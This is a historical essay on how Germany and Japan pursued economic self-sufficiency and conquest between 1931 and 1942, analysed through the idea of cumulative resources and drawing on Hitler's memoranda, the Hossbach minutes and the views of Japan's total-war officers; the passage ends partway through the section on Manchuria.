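# Self-sufficiency and conquest in Germany and Japan in the 1930s: the belief that captured resources add to power

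## What does it mean to say that a resource is cumulative?

Between 1931 and 1942 Germany and Japan each tried to conquer an empire that could feed, fuel and arm itself. Germany's leaders wanted the farmland of eastern Europe and the oil beyond it. Japan's wanted the coal and iron of Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and later the oil and rubber of Southeast Asia. Both countries imported much of what a modern war consumes, and leaders in both had come to think that a blockade could cripple them. They sought autarky, which is economic self-sufficiency, above all for war, inside territory that a state controls. They also thought that conquered territory would help them conquer more, since a state with more steel, oil and grain can fight longer wars against bigger opponents. Political scientists call a resource cumulative if owning it helps the owner to protect or acquire other resources, and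 the leaders believed they were fighting for resources of this kind.

### The definition

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), took the term "cumulative" from Robert Dahl, who had applied it to inequalities within a country. Where landlords can evict their tenants and see how they vote, land brings them political power, which in turn protects their land, though a secret ballot weakens this link. Dahl argued that people fight harder over one advantage when it determines who gets the others, and Van Evera thinks the same is true of states.

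Van Evera compares a resource's usefulness for gaining or keeping other resources with the cost of extracting it, including the cost of policing and governing the place it comes from. If usefulness exceeds cost, the resource is cumulative. If the two are equal, it doesn't change its owner's power. If cost exceeds usefulness, it is negative-cumulative, or a "millstone," as he calls it, and its owner would be stronger without it. Germany's arms industry, for example, is more useful for gaining other resources than Cuba's tobacco surplus. Kuwait's oil would cost a conqueror less to police than Vietnam's farm surplus, presumably because a small garrison can guard an oilfield but no garrison can watch every rice farmer.

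The value of a resource changes with technology and politics. Navies needed mast timber and pitch until they adopted steam, and then they needed coal. Uranium had little military value before the atomic bomb. Farmland was what Hitler most wanted in the east, but Van Evera thinks it lost much of its value to conquerors once nationalism had made the people living on it expensive to police. A resource's value can also be indirect. American planners in the Cold War worried about Soviet bases in the Caribbean chiefly because the bases might stop reinforcements from reaching Europe. Europe might then be lost, and that might eventually expose North America.

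A captured resource is usually worth less to the conqueror than to the previous owner. Van Evera calls this gap the transfer discount. Its size depends on how willing and able the conquered people are to resist, how good the conqueror's police are, and how much local cooperation the work requires. If the discount is total, the conqueror gets no use from a captured steel mill but still gains relative to the enemy that lost it. Very occasionally, a resource is worth more to the conqueror than to the previous owner. Van Evera's example is Indian Kashmir, which has a Muslim majority and might cost Pakistan less to govern than it costs India.

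Cumulativity also depends on how easy it is to take territory. A state gains little from ten extra divisions when attacks usually fail, because it cannot seize much with them and does not badly need them to hold what it has. When attacks usually succeed, a small advantage can be enough to take a province, which can then add to that advantage. So a general who expects quick victories should value a coalfield more than a general who expects trench warfare.

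### Adding, easing and compounding

"Conquest feeds on itself" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the rest.

In the most modest sense, resources are cumulative if a conqueror can add captured economies to its own. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), which Van Evera considers the best discussion of the subject, uses this sense. A captured economy counts in full if the conqueror draws on it as heavily as on its own, and counts for half if the conqueror manages only half that rate. Account books can show the rate roughly, and Liberman's figures for occupied western Europe are large.

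In his lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War* (2018), Van Evera calls a resource cumulative if controlling it enables control of another, so that one gain makes the next easier. Czechoslovakia is a good example. Three of the ten armoured divisions that led the German attack on France in 1940 used vehicles looted from the Czechs. But adding to a state's resources does not guarantee that its next conquest will be easier, because a state may increase its output by a quarter and then face an opponent three times its size.

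The claim that a lead compounds is different again. It means that the lead grows without further conquest. Suppose one state has an output of 125 and its rival 100, and both grow by 5 per cent a year. Ten years later the ratio is still 1.25 to 1. The lead compounds only if being ahead makes the leader grow faster. If the leader grows by 10 per cent a year and the rival by 5, the ratio reaches about 2 to 1 in the same ten years. Van Evera's definition does not imply this kind of growth. A state that has captured one coalfield needs another campaign to capture a second, against an opponent that has had time to prepare.

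### A ledger for conquest

Van Evera's basic definition subtracts the cost of extraction and stops there. Later in the same chapter he adds that a conquest can become a millstone if it is expensive to defend against outsiders, or if it provokes balancing, which means that other states arm or ally against the one that is growing. A home-made formula, which neither Van Evera nor Liberman uses, puts all of this on one line:

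**net gain = output extracted − policing and defence costs − power that opponents add in response**

Take an invented province, neutral until now, that produces 100 units a year. Its own government could have put 50 of them into a war. The conqueror extracts 40, spends 10 on police and administration, and spends 5 on guarding the new frontier. (The transfer discount is 20: the old government's 50, less the 30 that remain to the conqueror after policing.)

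| | Neighbours do nothing | Neighbours rearm and ally |
|---|---|---|
| Output extracted | 40 | 40 |
| Policing and defence costs | −15 | −15 |
| Power that opponents add | 0 | −45 |
| **Net gain** | **+25** | **−20** |

The province, its garrison and the coal it sends out are the same in both cases, and only the decisions of foreign governments differ. Extraction can begin within months, while their new alliances and arms programmes may take years, so a conqueror can have a real surplus for some time and still be heading for a loss.

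The arithmetic is crude because allies and tanks cannot be converted precisely into units of output. The result also depends on the province having been neutral. If it had already been an enemy, the conqueror would have removed 50 units of opposition as well, and the result would have been +30 instead of −20.

Still, the opponents' entry was important in the Japanese case. *Vassals can be good for you*, a Times Higher Education review of Liberman's book, quotes a passage on how Japan's move into Southeast Asia led to a clash with the United States, whose military and industrial strength greatly outweighed Japan's.

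### Why cumulative resources should make war likelier

Van Evera hypothesizes that war becomes more likely as resources become more cumulative. If the outcome of one dispute decides who wins the next, a state has reason to defend what it has more fiercely, to seize more, and to stop others from doing the same. It also has reason to destroy what it cannot keep, as retreating armies do when they burn crops. A state can accept losing a dispute if the outcome has no effect on later ones.

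Van Evera's main example is Germany and Japan. He argues that each sought a wider empire because it believed that an enemy blockade could strangle its economy and that a wider empire would prevent this. He adds that American resistance rested on the same premise, since Americans feared what Germany and Japan could do with the resources of western Europe and East Asia. A conquest that looks more valuable will therefore lead other states to do more to undo it.

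Van Evera thinks that governments overstate cumulativity more often than not, and that his hypotheses explain far more history when applied to leaders' beliefs than to the facts. But he accepts Liberman's evidence that the industrial regions of the 1940s were valuable to a conqueror, so on his account the German and Japanese leaders' belief had some basis.

Van Evera's support for the causal claim is thin: a footnote with some of Hitler's remarks, an article on Hitler and oil, and a Japanese army document of July 1940 that called for a self-sufficient economic sphere. He set out to test three of the book's five hypotheses, but not the one on cumulative resources. Allan Stam (2001) noted this in a review and thought the tests were less successful than the theory. Quotations can show that leaders talked this way, but historians still disagree about whether the belief motivated them or gave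 them a respectable reason for what they wanted anyway.

### The blockade of 1914–19

The fear of strangulation came from the First World War. When the war began in August 1914, the British and French navies cut Germany off from the oceans with a line from the English Channel to Norway. Alan Kramer's *Naval Blockade of Germany* (2020), in 1914-1918-online, reports that German merchant ships had left the oceans within a week. Of about 1,500 ships, the Allies captured 245, and another 1,059 sat in neutral ports.

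At first many goods still reached Germany despite the blockade. Exports from New York to Germany fell from 90.7 million dollars to 5.8 million in the first year or so of the war, but exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from 20 million to 104 million, and much of that probably went on to Germany. In March 1915 the Allies extended the ban to all goods going to or from Germany. They then pressed the neutral states into limiting their trade, and the American entry into the war in April 1917 stopped most of what remained. By 1918 German imports were a fifth of their prewar volume. The Allies continued the blockade after the armistice of November 1918, let relief food through from March 1919, and ended it only in July, after the Treaty of Versailles.

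Germans in the cities went hungry, and in the "turnip winter" of 1916–17 potatoes ran short and people lived on swedes. Kramer puts civilian deaths from diseases linked to hunger at 478,500 to 800,000. Mary Elisabeth Cox's *The blockade in the first World War* (2024) gives 424,000 to 763,000, or between half and one per cent of the population. Her earlier study, *Hunger games* (2015), used the heights and weights of nearly 600,000 German schoolchildren, measured between 1914 and 1924, and found severe malnutrition, which was worst among working-class children.

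It is unclear how much of this the blockade caused. Cox blames it for the children's malnutrition, but Kramer thinks it explains much less than Germans believed. Before the war Germany imported only about a fifth of its food by calories, though 42 per cent of its fats. Then the army took two-thirds of the men who worked the farms and many of the horses, and the area under wheat shrank by almost a third. The government capped food prices, so farmers kept their produce back or sold it illegally. Germany had also gone to war with its own suppliers and customers. Countries at war with it by 1917 had bought 5.7 billion of its 10 billion marks of exports in 1913.

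Kramer estimates that the blockade and related economic warfare caused at most half of the damage that came from outside, and that domestic causes probably did more harm than outside ones. Together, those judgements would put the blockade's share of the total damage below a quarter. The schoolchildren's measurements are much better evidence of hunger than of its cause, so Cox may be right about how severe the hunger was and Kramer may be right about what caused it.

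The Nazi leadership interpreted the episode differently from Kramer. It studied the war years closely and concluded that Germany must never again depend on imports that an enemy could stop. Its remedies were synthetic rubber and oil, more food from German soil, and a large economic bloc under German domination. It could also have concluded that Germany should avoid fighting its suppliers. Japanese army planners, who had watched the war from a distance, also decided that only a self-sufficient state could win a long war.

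### The break-up of world trade after 1929

Buying raw materials, the alternative to seizing them, also began to look precarious in the early 1930s. Jacks and Novy (2019), in *Trade blocs and trade wars during the interwar period*, calculate that world exports fell by 49.1 per cent in real terms between 1929 and 1932, while world output fell by 10.1 per cent. The physical volume of goods exported fell less. Kevin O'Rourke, in *Two Great Trade Collapses*, reports that export volumes fell over the same years by 31.5 per cent for Europe, 41.5 per cent for North America and only 4.5 per cent for everywhere else.

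Prices probably explain most of the gap between the two sets of figures. Raw materials became much cheaper. The gold price of rubber in Malaya fell by 84 per cent in two years, so the world was not running out of rubber. An industrial country with few raw materials of its own had to sell manufactures to pay for imports, and its trouble was finding customers. O'Rourke finds that world trade in manufactures fell by more than 40 per cent between 1929 and 1933, while trade in everything else fell by less than 7 per cent.

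Governments meanwhile raised trade barriers. Across 32 countries the average tariff rose from 14.5 per cent in 1928 to over 22.5 per cent in 1932, and quotas and controls on foreign currency often restricted trade more than tariffs did. The United States passed the Smoot-Hawley tariff in June 1930. Britain, which had been the main free-trading power, gave up free trade in 1931 and agreed at the Ottawa conference of 1932 to favour goods from its own empire.

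The British measures redirected trade more than they shrank it. *When Britain Turned Inward* (de Bromhead, Fernihough and colleagues, 2019) examines 258 product categories and attributes only about a quarter of the fall in British imports between 1929 and 1933 to protection. But according to an article from the Washington International Trade Association, the empire's share of British imports rose from under 30 per cent to over 40 per cent, and protection explains about two-thirds of the rise between 1930 and 1935. Countries outside the empire were affected by both the fall in imports and the shift towards imperial suppliers.

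It is less clear that anyone aimed these barriers at Germany or Japan, though the motive would have mattered little to a manufacturer in Osaka who had just lost a colonial market. Jacks and Novy argue that governments mostly raised them against all countries, as a defence against falling prices, and that deliberate retaliation was rare. They also find that trade within the British Commonwealth had begun to intensify soon after the First World War, long before Ottawa. In the account from WITA, rivalry mattered more, as Britain, France and Japan came to see trade policy as a way to frustrate competitors.

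### German and Japanese expansion, 1931–42

| Year | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | | Japanese troops begin to seize Manchuria (September) |
| 1932 | | Japan sets up Manchukuo, a nominally independent state in Manchuria that it controls until 1945 |
| 1933 | Hitler becomes chancellor (January) | Japan takes the neighbouring province of Jehol and announces that it will leave the League of Nations |
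| 1936 | German troops enter the Rhineland, which the Treaty of Versailles had demilitarised (March) | |
| 1937 | | Full-scale war with China begins (July) |
| 1938 | Germany annexes Austria (March) and the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia (October) | |
| 1939 | Germany occupies the rest of the Czech lands (March) and invades Poland (September); Britain and France declare war | |
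| 1940 | Germany conquers Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France (April to June) | Japan occupies northern French Indochina (September) |
| 1941 | Germany invades Yugoslavia and Greece (April) and the Soviet Union (June), and declares war on the United States (December) | Japan occupies southern Indochina (July); the United States cuts off its oil; Japan attacks American and British territories (December) |
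| 1942 | German armies drive towards the oilfields of the Caucasus (summer) | Japan completes its conquest of Malaya, Singapore, the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and most of Burma (by May) |

Germany and Japan expanded separately, with little joint planning, but their expansions affected each other. Germany's victories in May and June 1940 left France and the Netherlands unable to defend their colonies in Asia, and Japanese troops were in Indochina three months later.

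## Why did Germany's leaders think they needed more territory?

Hitler thought Germany had more people than its soil could feed. He considered limiting births, getting more out of German farms, buying food with exports, and taking land from other countries, and concluded that only the last would work. He argued this in print in 1925 and in private to his commanders in 1937. Shortages in the German economy between those years seemed to him to confirm it.

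### The case against living by exports

In *Mein Kampf*, whose first volume came out in 1925, Hitler argued that Germany's rulers before 1914 had chosen the wrong way to provide for a growing population. He rejected limiting births because he thought it kept the weak alive. He rejected farming German soil more intensively because people's wants grew even faster than their numbers, and because harvests could not keep increasing forever. He also argued that a people in a small area was easier to defeat, since an attacker could overrun it quickly.

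That left exports and land. Hitler granted that industry and trade would bring results sooner, because settling farmers could take centuries. But he compared fast industrial growth to a soap bubble, and he thought it would lead to war anyway, because Britain would not tolerate the competition. He also argued that the British had won their own markets by force and then turned "every gain in economic strength into political power", although Germans who believed in a "peaceful economic conquest" of the world cited Britain as proof. The power Hitler described is close to what Van Evera means by a cumulative resource.

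Hitler wanted land in Europe because he thought most colonies unsuitable for European settlers. He believed that farmland next to Germany would let the country feed itself from within its own economy, which would matter most in a crisis. He argued that Germany could take this land only from Russia, and that before the First World War it should have given up colonies, a war fleet and world trade to win Britain's friendship and so protect its rear. In the second volume of Mein Kampf, published in 1926, he turned this criticism of past policy into a programme. German History in Documents and Images notes that he now planned openly to conquer Lebensraum, or "living space", in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. The word meant land that Germans would settle and that would supply them with food and raw materials.

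Hitler returned to the subject in an untitled 1928 book, now known as *Zweites Buch* ("Second Book"), which he never published. He gave another reason for distrusting exports, which was that more countries were industrialising and American manufacturers' large home market let them undercut European ones. Writing in HistoryNet, the historian Gerhard Weinberg, who identified the manuscript after the war, guesses that Hitler held it back at first because *Mein Kampf* was selling badly in 1928, and that after 1933 he had no need to advertise his intentions. A German edition appeared in 1961.

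### The foreign-currency shortage and the New Plan

When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Germany urgently needed foreign currency. Suppliers of oil, ore and cotton generally wanted dollars or pounds, which Germany could get by exporting or borrowing. Foreign loans had covered its trade deficits in the later 1920s but dried up between 1929 and 1931, according to *Sovereign debt restructurings and international trade* (Accominotti, Albers and colleagues, 2023). After a financial crisis in the summer of 1931, the government stopped people from changing marks freely and rationed foreign currency among importers based on their past imports. Ralf Banken, in a study for the Bundesbank, finds that the central bank's reserves still fell from 1.7 billion marks at the end of August to 1.2 billion in early December.

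Rearmament then increased imports. The historian Richard Evans says in his lecture *Autarky* that imports of raw materials rose by nearly a third between early 1932 and mid-1934. Quarterly exports fell from 1,260 million marks at the end of 1933 to 990 million by the following spring. German goods were expensive because other countries had devalued their currencies and Germany had not. Germany's gold and currency reserves fell by more than half in 1934, and in June the government suspended payment on all its foreign debts.

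Hjalmar Schacht, who ran the central bank and became economics minister that summer, introduced the New Plan in September. It required a permit for every import. In a speech on the "Miracle of Finance" and the "New Plan", Schacht (1938) called his reasoning simple and primitive. A country should buy no more than it can pay for, choose what it needs most urgently, and buy from whoever will take its goods in exchange, even if someone else is cheaper. Schacht had financed rearmament largely by creating money, but he pointed out that banknotes can't be made into cannon or bread.

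Germany traded with many countries through clearing agreements, which let them trade without dollars. A German who bought Hungarian wheat, for example, paid marks to an office in Berlin, which used them to pay Germans who had sold goods to Hungary. An office in Budapest did the same in Hungarian money. Hungary could therefore use what it earned in Germany only to buy German goods or pay debts it owed there.

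According to Schacht's figures for 1934 to 1937, import permits favoured raw materials and food over finished goods. By quantity, imports of finished goods fell by 63 per cent, while imports of ores rose by 132 per cent, petroleum by 116, grain by 102 and rubber by 71. A trade deficit of 284 million marks in 1934 became a surplus of 550 million in 1936. Schacht was defending his own record, but he also called the plan horrible and described a merchant who had decorated his exhibition stand with the forty or so forms an exporter had to fill in.

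South-eastern Europe's share of German imports grew from 7.5 per cent in 1928 to 22 per cent in 1938. Evans thinks the regime was steering trade towards countries it expected to conquer. It is less clear that Germany got unusually good terms there. Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, examined secret German records of foreign-exchange balances for 1938–40 and found that Germany had exploited the smaller countries only slightly through trade policy alone.

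The New Plan gave arms factories priority, but it didn't make Germany less dependent on imports. By 1937 the country was importing more than twice as much ore and petroleum as it had three years earlier.

### The memorandum of August 1936

By 1936 Germany had to divide scarce foreign currency between imports of food and raw materials. Hitler responded in a secret paper, which appears in English as *Hitler's Confidential Memo on Autarky* (1936). He began with the Soviet Union, whose army was growing every year, and predicted a struggle that would end in the annihilation of the German people if Germany lost. He concluded that rearmament had to come before everything else.

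He then argued that Germany was overpopulated and could not feed itself. The recovery had made this worse, because by his count some 20 million people who had once lived on at most 50 marks a month now had at least 100, and they were buying more food. German farms could not produce much more, and exports were unlikely to grow because foreign competition was too severe. Spending the foreign currency needed for raw materials on food would damage industry, and he refused to slow rearmament.

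Some people had evidently suggested making fewer shells and storing the copper. Hitler replied that no state could store enough raw material for more than about a year of war, and that it was better to start a war with full ammunition depots and no copper than the other way round. He treated the choice as all or nothing, though a country can do some of both. His argument about money was stronger, because Germany had owned large assets abroad during the First World War and had not been able to turn them into enough fuel, rubber, copper or tin.

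So Germany had to make what it could at home, whatever the cost. Hitler wanted the expansion of fuel production finished within 18 months and mass production of synthetic rubber secured at once. He thought an expensive German tyre was better than a cheap foreign one that Germany had no currency to buy. He dismissed complaints about German iron ore in the same way. German ore contained 26 per cent iron, compared with 45 per cent for Swedish ore, so a furnace would need nearly four tons of German ore to make a ton of iron, instead of a little over two tons of Swedish ore.

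Hitler called all of this a "temporary easing". He wrote that the lasting answer was to extend Germany's living space, or its sources of food and raw materials, and that the political leadership would "one day" have to do so. He named no country and no date for the conquest, but he ended by ordering that the army be ready for action and the economy ready for war within four years.

Autarky was therefore a means to conquest. Synthetic fuel and rubber would keep the army moving despite a blockade until it had taken land that could supply Germany permanently. In Hitler's scheme, each new fuel plant made war easier to start instead of weakening the case for it. Evans also reads the policy as a temporary expedient. The regime's borrowing fits this reading. According to Evans's *The Third Reich in Power*, neither Hitler nor his economic managers worried much about the debt, because they expected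 territorial expansion to pay it off.

### What the Four-Year Plan achieved

In October 1936 Hitler put Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, in charge of a Four-Year Plan to carry out the memorandum. The table compares Hitler's figures with the results Evans gives in his lecture.

| | German output in 1936, according to Hitler | Output Hitler thought possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | 700,000–800,000 tons | 3 million tons | Output rose 63 per cent between 1936 and 1938 |
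| Synthetic rubber | A few thousand tons | 70,000–80,000 tons | Covered 5 per cent of German rubber consumption in 1938 |
| Iron ore | 7 million tons | 20–25 million tons, or even 30 million | Imports reached 21 million tons in 1938, up from 4.5 million in 1933 |

If the 63 per cent applies to Hitler's starting figure, Germany produced about 1.1 to 1.3 million tons of petroleum in 1938, or roughly 40 per cent of what he wanted. Synthetic petroleum output grew by 69 per cent between 1937 and 1939. Aluminium output rose by 70 per cent between 1936 and 1938, but the factories depended on imports. By 1939 man-made fibres made up 43 per cent of the material in military uniforms. Steel was still so scarce in 1937 that the air force got a third of what it wanted for aircraft, and aircraft production fell the following year. Evans judges that the plan failed overall.

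Germany came somewhat closer to self-sufficiency in food. By 1939 it produced all its own bread, potatoes, sugar and meat, but still imported about 15 per cent of its food. The worst gaps were in fats, where home production met about half of demand, and in vegetable oils, where it met less than a tenth.

The Nazis' own rearmament had caused part of Germany's food deficit. The state took farmland for airfields, barracks and motorways, and cleared 5,600 farms to build fortifications on the western border. The number of rural workers fell by 1.4 million between 1933 and 1939, partly because towns offered better-paid jobs. Nazi leaders nonetheless took the remaining deficit as further proof that Germany needed land in the east.

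### The meeting of 5 November 1937

Fifteen months after the memorandum, Hitler spoke for several hours to Göring, War Minister Werner von Blomberg, Foreign Minister Konstantin von Neurath, army chief Werner von Fritsch, and navy chief Erich Raeder. Hitler's military adjutant, Hossbach, wrote up the minutes five days later, and historians usually call them the Hossbach memorandum. According to these minutes, *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (Hossbach, 1937), Hitler asked the men to treat what he said as his testament if he died.

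Hitler first considered autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. He thought Germany could supply its own coal, iron and light metals, but not its copper or tin, and that its timber supply limited how much synthetic textile it could make. He ruled out self-sufficiency in food entirely, because the population was growing by 560,000 a year, the soil was showing signs of exhaustion, and the foreign currency spent on imported food could reach catastrophic levels after a bad harvest. In 1936 he had demanded complete self-sufficiency wherever it was feasible, but he now told his commanders that it was untenable for the economy as a whole.

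In the memorandum he had complained mostly about the lack of foreign currency. Now he said that transport was a bigger problem than money, because German trade travelled over sea routes that Britain dominated. The last war had shown how this endangered Germany's food supply. He also argued that states that lived by foreign trade were militarily weak, and that former food exporters were building industries of their own. (Britain was likely to close the sea routes only in a war, so the danger was greatest for a Germany that expected to fight Britain.) The only remedy he saw was more territory in Europe.

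Hitler also said that Germany had to solve its problem of space by 1943–45 at the latest, because its position would only get worse after that. Other countries were rearming, German equipment would become obsolete, any year might bring a food crisis that Germany lacked the foreign currency to relieve, and he and the other leaders of the movement were ageing. Political scientists call this a window, a period in which a state expects its relative power to fall soon, so war now looks better than war later. He would attack the Czechs earlier if civil war paralysed the French army or France was tied down in a war with another country. He thought a war between Italy and the Western powers might give him the chance as early as 1938.

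### The sum for Austria and Czechoslovakia

Hitler's first targets were Austria and Czechoslovakia. He told his commanders that annexing them would yield food for 5 to 6 million people, if Germany could force 2 million people out of Czechoslovakia and 1 million out of Austria. He also expected the annexations to shorten Germany's frontiers, free troops for other purposes, and allow Germany to raise about 12 new divisions, one for every million inhabitants.

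If the 3 million people to be expelled ate average rations, removing them would account for between half and three-fifths of the food gained. The rest would have to come from a farm surplus or from feeding the remaining inhabitants less. The figure of 12 divisions is also odd, because Austria and Czechoslovakia had more than 20 million people between them, and one division per million should have given well over 12 even after the expulsions. Hitler was presumably counting only people he thought fit to serve as German soldiers.

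Germany's leaders reasoned that one conquest would make the next easier. They expected that defeating Czechoslovakia would give Germany more soldiers, remove an enemy from its flank in a war with France, and make Poland more likely to stay neutral.

In terms of the formula for net gain, Hitler expected defence costs to fall because the frontiers would be shorter. He didn't mention the cost of policing the people who stayed. He expected almost no response from opponents over these two countries, because he thought Britain, and probably France, had already written off the Czechs. He expected the rest of the world to keep arming, and he knew it was doing so because it expected a German attack. But he treated this only as a reason to attack soon, and never as something that would reduce the gain from attacking.

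Further east, too, Hitler wanted farmland without the people who lived on it. He told the meeting that it was "not a matter of acquiring population but of gaining space" for agriculture. Van Evera doubts the value of conquering farmland because of the cost of policing its inhabitants, but Hitler planned to remove them. Hitler also wanted sources of raw materials close to Germany, but he did not ask for industrial regions with their workforces. Liberman's evidence that conquerors could profit from the factories of western Europe therefore concerns a different kind of conquest from the one Hitler was proposing.

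### The objections

Schacht had already lost his argument. He had opposed the Four-Year Plan and Göring's appointment. According to the Nuremberg tribunal's account of the quarrel, which PHDN reproduces, he wanted less spending on arms, tighter government credit, more caution with foreign exchange, and fewer uneconomic plants, especially for synthetics. Carl Goerdeler, the price commissioner, had also urged slower rearmament, without success. Schacht supported rearmament but objected to its pace and cost, and in his 1938 speech he boasted that his credit policy had given Germany an armament "second to none". He left the economics ministry on 26 November 1937, three weeks after the meeting.

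At the meeting, Blomberg and Fritsch insisted repeatedly that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies. Fritsch estimated that even if France were fighting Italy, the Alpine front would occupy only about twenty French divisions, and the French would still outnumber the Germans in the west. Blomberg said that Germany's western fortifications were of little value, that the four motorised divisions meant for that front could barely move, and that the Czech defences had become as strong as the Maginot Line, France's border fortifications. Neurath doubted that a war between Italy and the Western powers was as close as Hitler supposed. Hitler answered that he was convinced Britain would stay out and that France would not fight without it.

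The generals disputed Hitler's assumption that other countries would do almost nothing in response. In Hossbach's account, nobody questioned whether Germany needed the land. By early February 1938, Blomberg, Fritsch and Neurath had all lost their posts. The two generals, Blomberg and Fritsch, lost theirs after personal scandals, one of which rested on a false accusation.

### How far the minutes record a plan

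Historians disagree about how much the minutes prove. *German History in Documents and Images* introduces them as proof beyond dispute that Hitler intended to start a European war as soon as possible. Wright and Stafford point out in *A Blueprint for World War?* that the service chiefs, not Hitler, had asked for the meeting. Steel was short and rearmament was falling behind, and they wanted him to decide how to divide the supply. Hossbach recorded the talks on armaments, which took up the second part of the meeting, in a single sentence. A. J. P. Taylor had gone further in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), treating the conference as a manoeuvre in domestic politics, meant to isolate Schacht and win conservatives over to more rearmament.

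The minutes are poor evidence of Hitler's timetable. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and the Sudetenland that October, although France was neither in civil war nor fighting Italy, and it was at war with Britain and France in 1939, years before the deadline. The minutes are better evidence of how Hitler reasoned. His audience was quarrelling over steel, so talk of scarcity and deadlines suited the occasion. But he had argued since the 1920s that Germany could not live by trade and must take land in the east, so he didn't invent the case for the meeting. We can't tell from this whether economic fear or racial ideology mattered more to him, because both were part of his thinking from the start.

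## Why did Japan's leaders think they needed an empire that could supply itself?

In Japan the case for conquest came from army staff officers, whereas in Germany it came from one man who had the power to act on it. Most of the Japanese officers were still majors and colonels in the 1920s, and they had studied why Germany lost the First World War. Historians call them total-war officers because they concluded that the next great war would use up a whole nation's resources and that only a self-sufficient state could win it. When Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, one of them, Tojo Hideki, was prime minister and another, Suzuki Teiichi, was head of economic planning.

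### What the army learned from Germany's defeat

The Japanese army had modelled itself on the German one, and after Germany's defeat in 1918 it badly wanted to know whether it had copied the wrong army. In *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, a ChinaTalk interview about his book *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987), the historian Michael Barnhart says that army studies concluded that Germany had had the best soldiers and weapons of the war, but had lost because its economy needed imports that the British navy stopped. This comforted the army because it meant that the German model was sound. Kramer's later work suggests that the studies overstated the blockade's role.

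Japan's leaders were alarmed because their country depended on imports even more than Germany had. By Barnhart's account, Japan bought 90 per cent of its petroleum abroad, mostly from the United States, and its main exports in 1920 were silk and salmon. It lacked both modern industry and the raw materials to supply it. The army proposed expanding the empire to take in territory that had those materials.

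In a 1917 study, written during the First World War, Koiso Kuniaki, a staff officer who became prime minister in 1944, argued that Japan must plan in peacetime for the raw materials it would need in a long war, and that China would have to supply many of those it lacked. Ugaki Kazunari, war minister for most of the years from 1924 to 1931, disbanded four of the army's 21 divisions in 1925 to help pay for aircraft and tanks. He then set up a bureau to plan the mobilisation of industry.

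Nagata Tetsuzan, whom many considered the most brilliant staff officer in Japan, ran that bureau's mobilisation section. He had spent seven years in Europe during and after the war and came home convinced that Japan was behind the other powers in preparing to fight with a nation's whole strength. According to *Planning for War* (2020), an essay on the army's elite, he and two other majors met at a hotel in Baden-Baden in October 1921 and agreed to ready the nation for total war and to break the clique that dominated the army's top posts. The clique's leading general was already organising the country for total war, so *Planning for War* suggests that the three majors also wanted promotion.

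Their study groups grew into a society of forty officers, the Issekikai, which included Tojo and Suzuki. At a meeting of one of the groups on 1 March 1928, Tojo summed up the discussion by saying that the army should prepare for war with the Soviet Union, and that it needed complete political control of Manchuria to do so. It did not need to prepare for war with China, which was "important only as a place to acquire raw materials". The officers thought that the United States had no need to fight in Asia, because it could live on its own raw materials, but they wanted a defensive plan in case it fought anyway. They seem to have assumed that other countries, too, would go to war mainly over supplies.

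As the date of that meeting shows, the officers were planning to take Manchuria well before the crash of 1929, which makes it harder to blame the expansion on the break-up of world trade. Silk, which made up 25 to 30 per cent of Japan's exports, also entered the United States duty-free even after the Smoot-Hawley tariff. The depression may still have made the public and the politicians more willing to accept what the officers did.

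### Spirit, supply and Takahashi's objection

Other officers cared more about Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 than about Germany's defeat. They credited the victory to the courage of soldiers who had charged Russian guns with bayonets. *Planning for War* gives more of the credit to foreign loans, weapons, diplomacy and the revolution in Russia. From 1909 until 1945, army manuals made the massed bayonet charge the main tactic in attack and defence.

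In the early 1930s such men gathered in the Imperial Way faction. Barnhart says they had little interest in self-sufficiency because they didn't believe Japan could ever match the West economically. They wanted to fight the Soviet Union by 1936. Nagata's Control Faction thought it absurd to take on a great power before Japan had the industry for it. An Imperial Way officer killed Nagata in his office in August 1935.

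In Barnhart's account, broadly, the officers who believed in spirit wanted war with China and those who believed in supply opposed it. Shimizu, in *The Manchurian Incident and its Global Impacts*, describes nearly the reverse. In his account, the Imperial Way faction was restrained abroad and wanted to build up and defend Manchuria, while the Control Faction pressed for a move into north China. Wanting self-sufficiency evidently didn't determine whether an officer favored attacking China, and the total-war officers themselves later split over the question.

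Takahashi Korekiyo, who served seven times as finance minister, thought Germany's mistake had been its choice of enemies. He wrote in 1920 that the militarist powers had lost overwhelmingly to Britain, the United States and France, and that Japan should follow the winners' example and spend its money on living standards. He did not object to an empire that Britain and the United States would tolerate, but he thought Japan was too poor to build a self-sufficient bloc out of Japan, Korea and Manchuria.

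Takahashi argued that Japan had little capital and needed it to buy raw materials, above all oil, from the United States. Yen invested in Manchurian mines and railways could not buy American oil, so he thought the venture weakened Japan both economically and militarily. In Van Evera's terms, he saw Manchuria as a millstone. The total-war officers could reply that the United States would stop selling Japan oil if the two countries went to war, which was true, but Takahashi wanted to avoid that war.

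In November 1935 Takahashi warned publicly that the army would lose the people's trust if it kept pushing for unreasonable budgets. Young officers murdered him on 26 February 1936 in an attempted coup. The coup failed, but it frightened many who agreed with him, and Japan's next big industrial programme came from the army. *Planning for War* argues that the killings removed the main opponents of war with the Western powers.

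### Ishiwara and the seizure of Manchuria

Ishiwara Kanji, another member of the Issekikai, became chief of operations in the Kwantung Army in October 1928. Its roughly 10,000 men guarded the ports and railway in southern Manchuria that Japan had taken over from Russia in 1905. Ishiwara had studied in Germany and taught military history. He expected a final war between Japan and the United States, and he believed that a conquering army could keep fighting with the resources it captured, which is close to a definition of cumulative resources. He wanted Manchuria as a base whose coal, iron and farmland would build up Japan's strength for use against the Soviet Union and, eventually, the United States.

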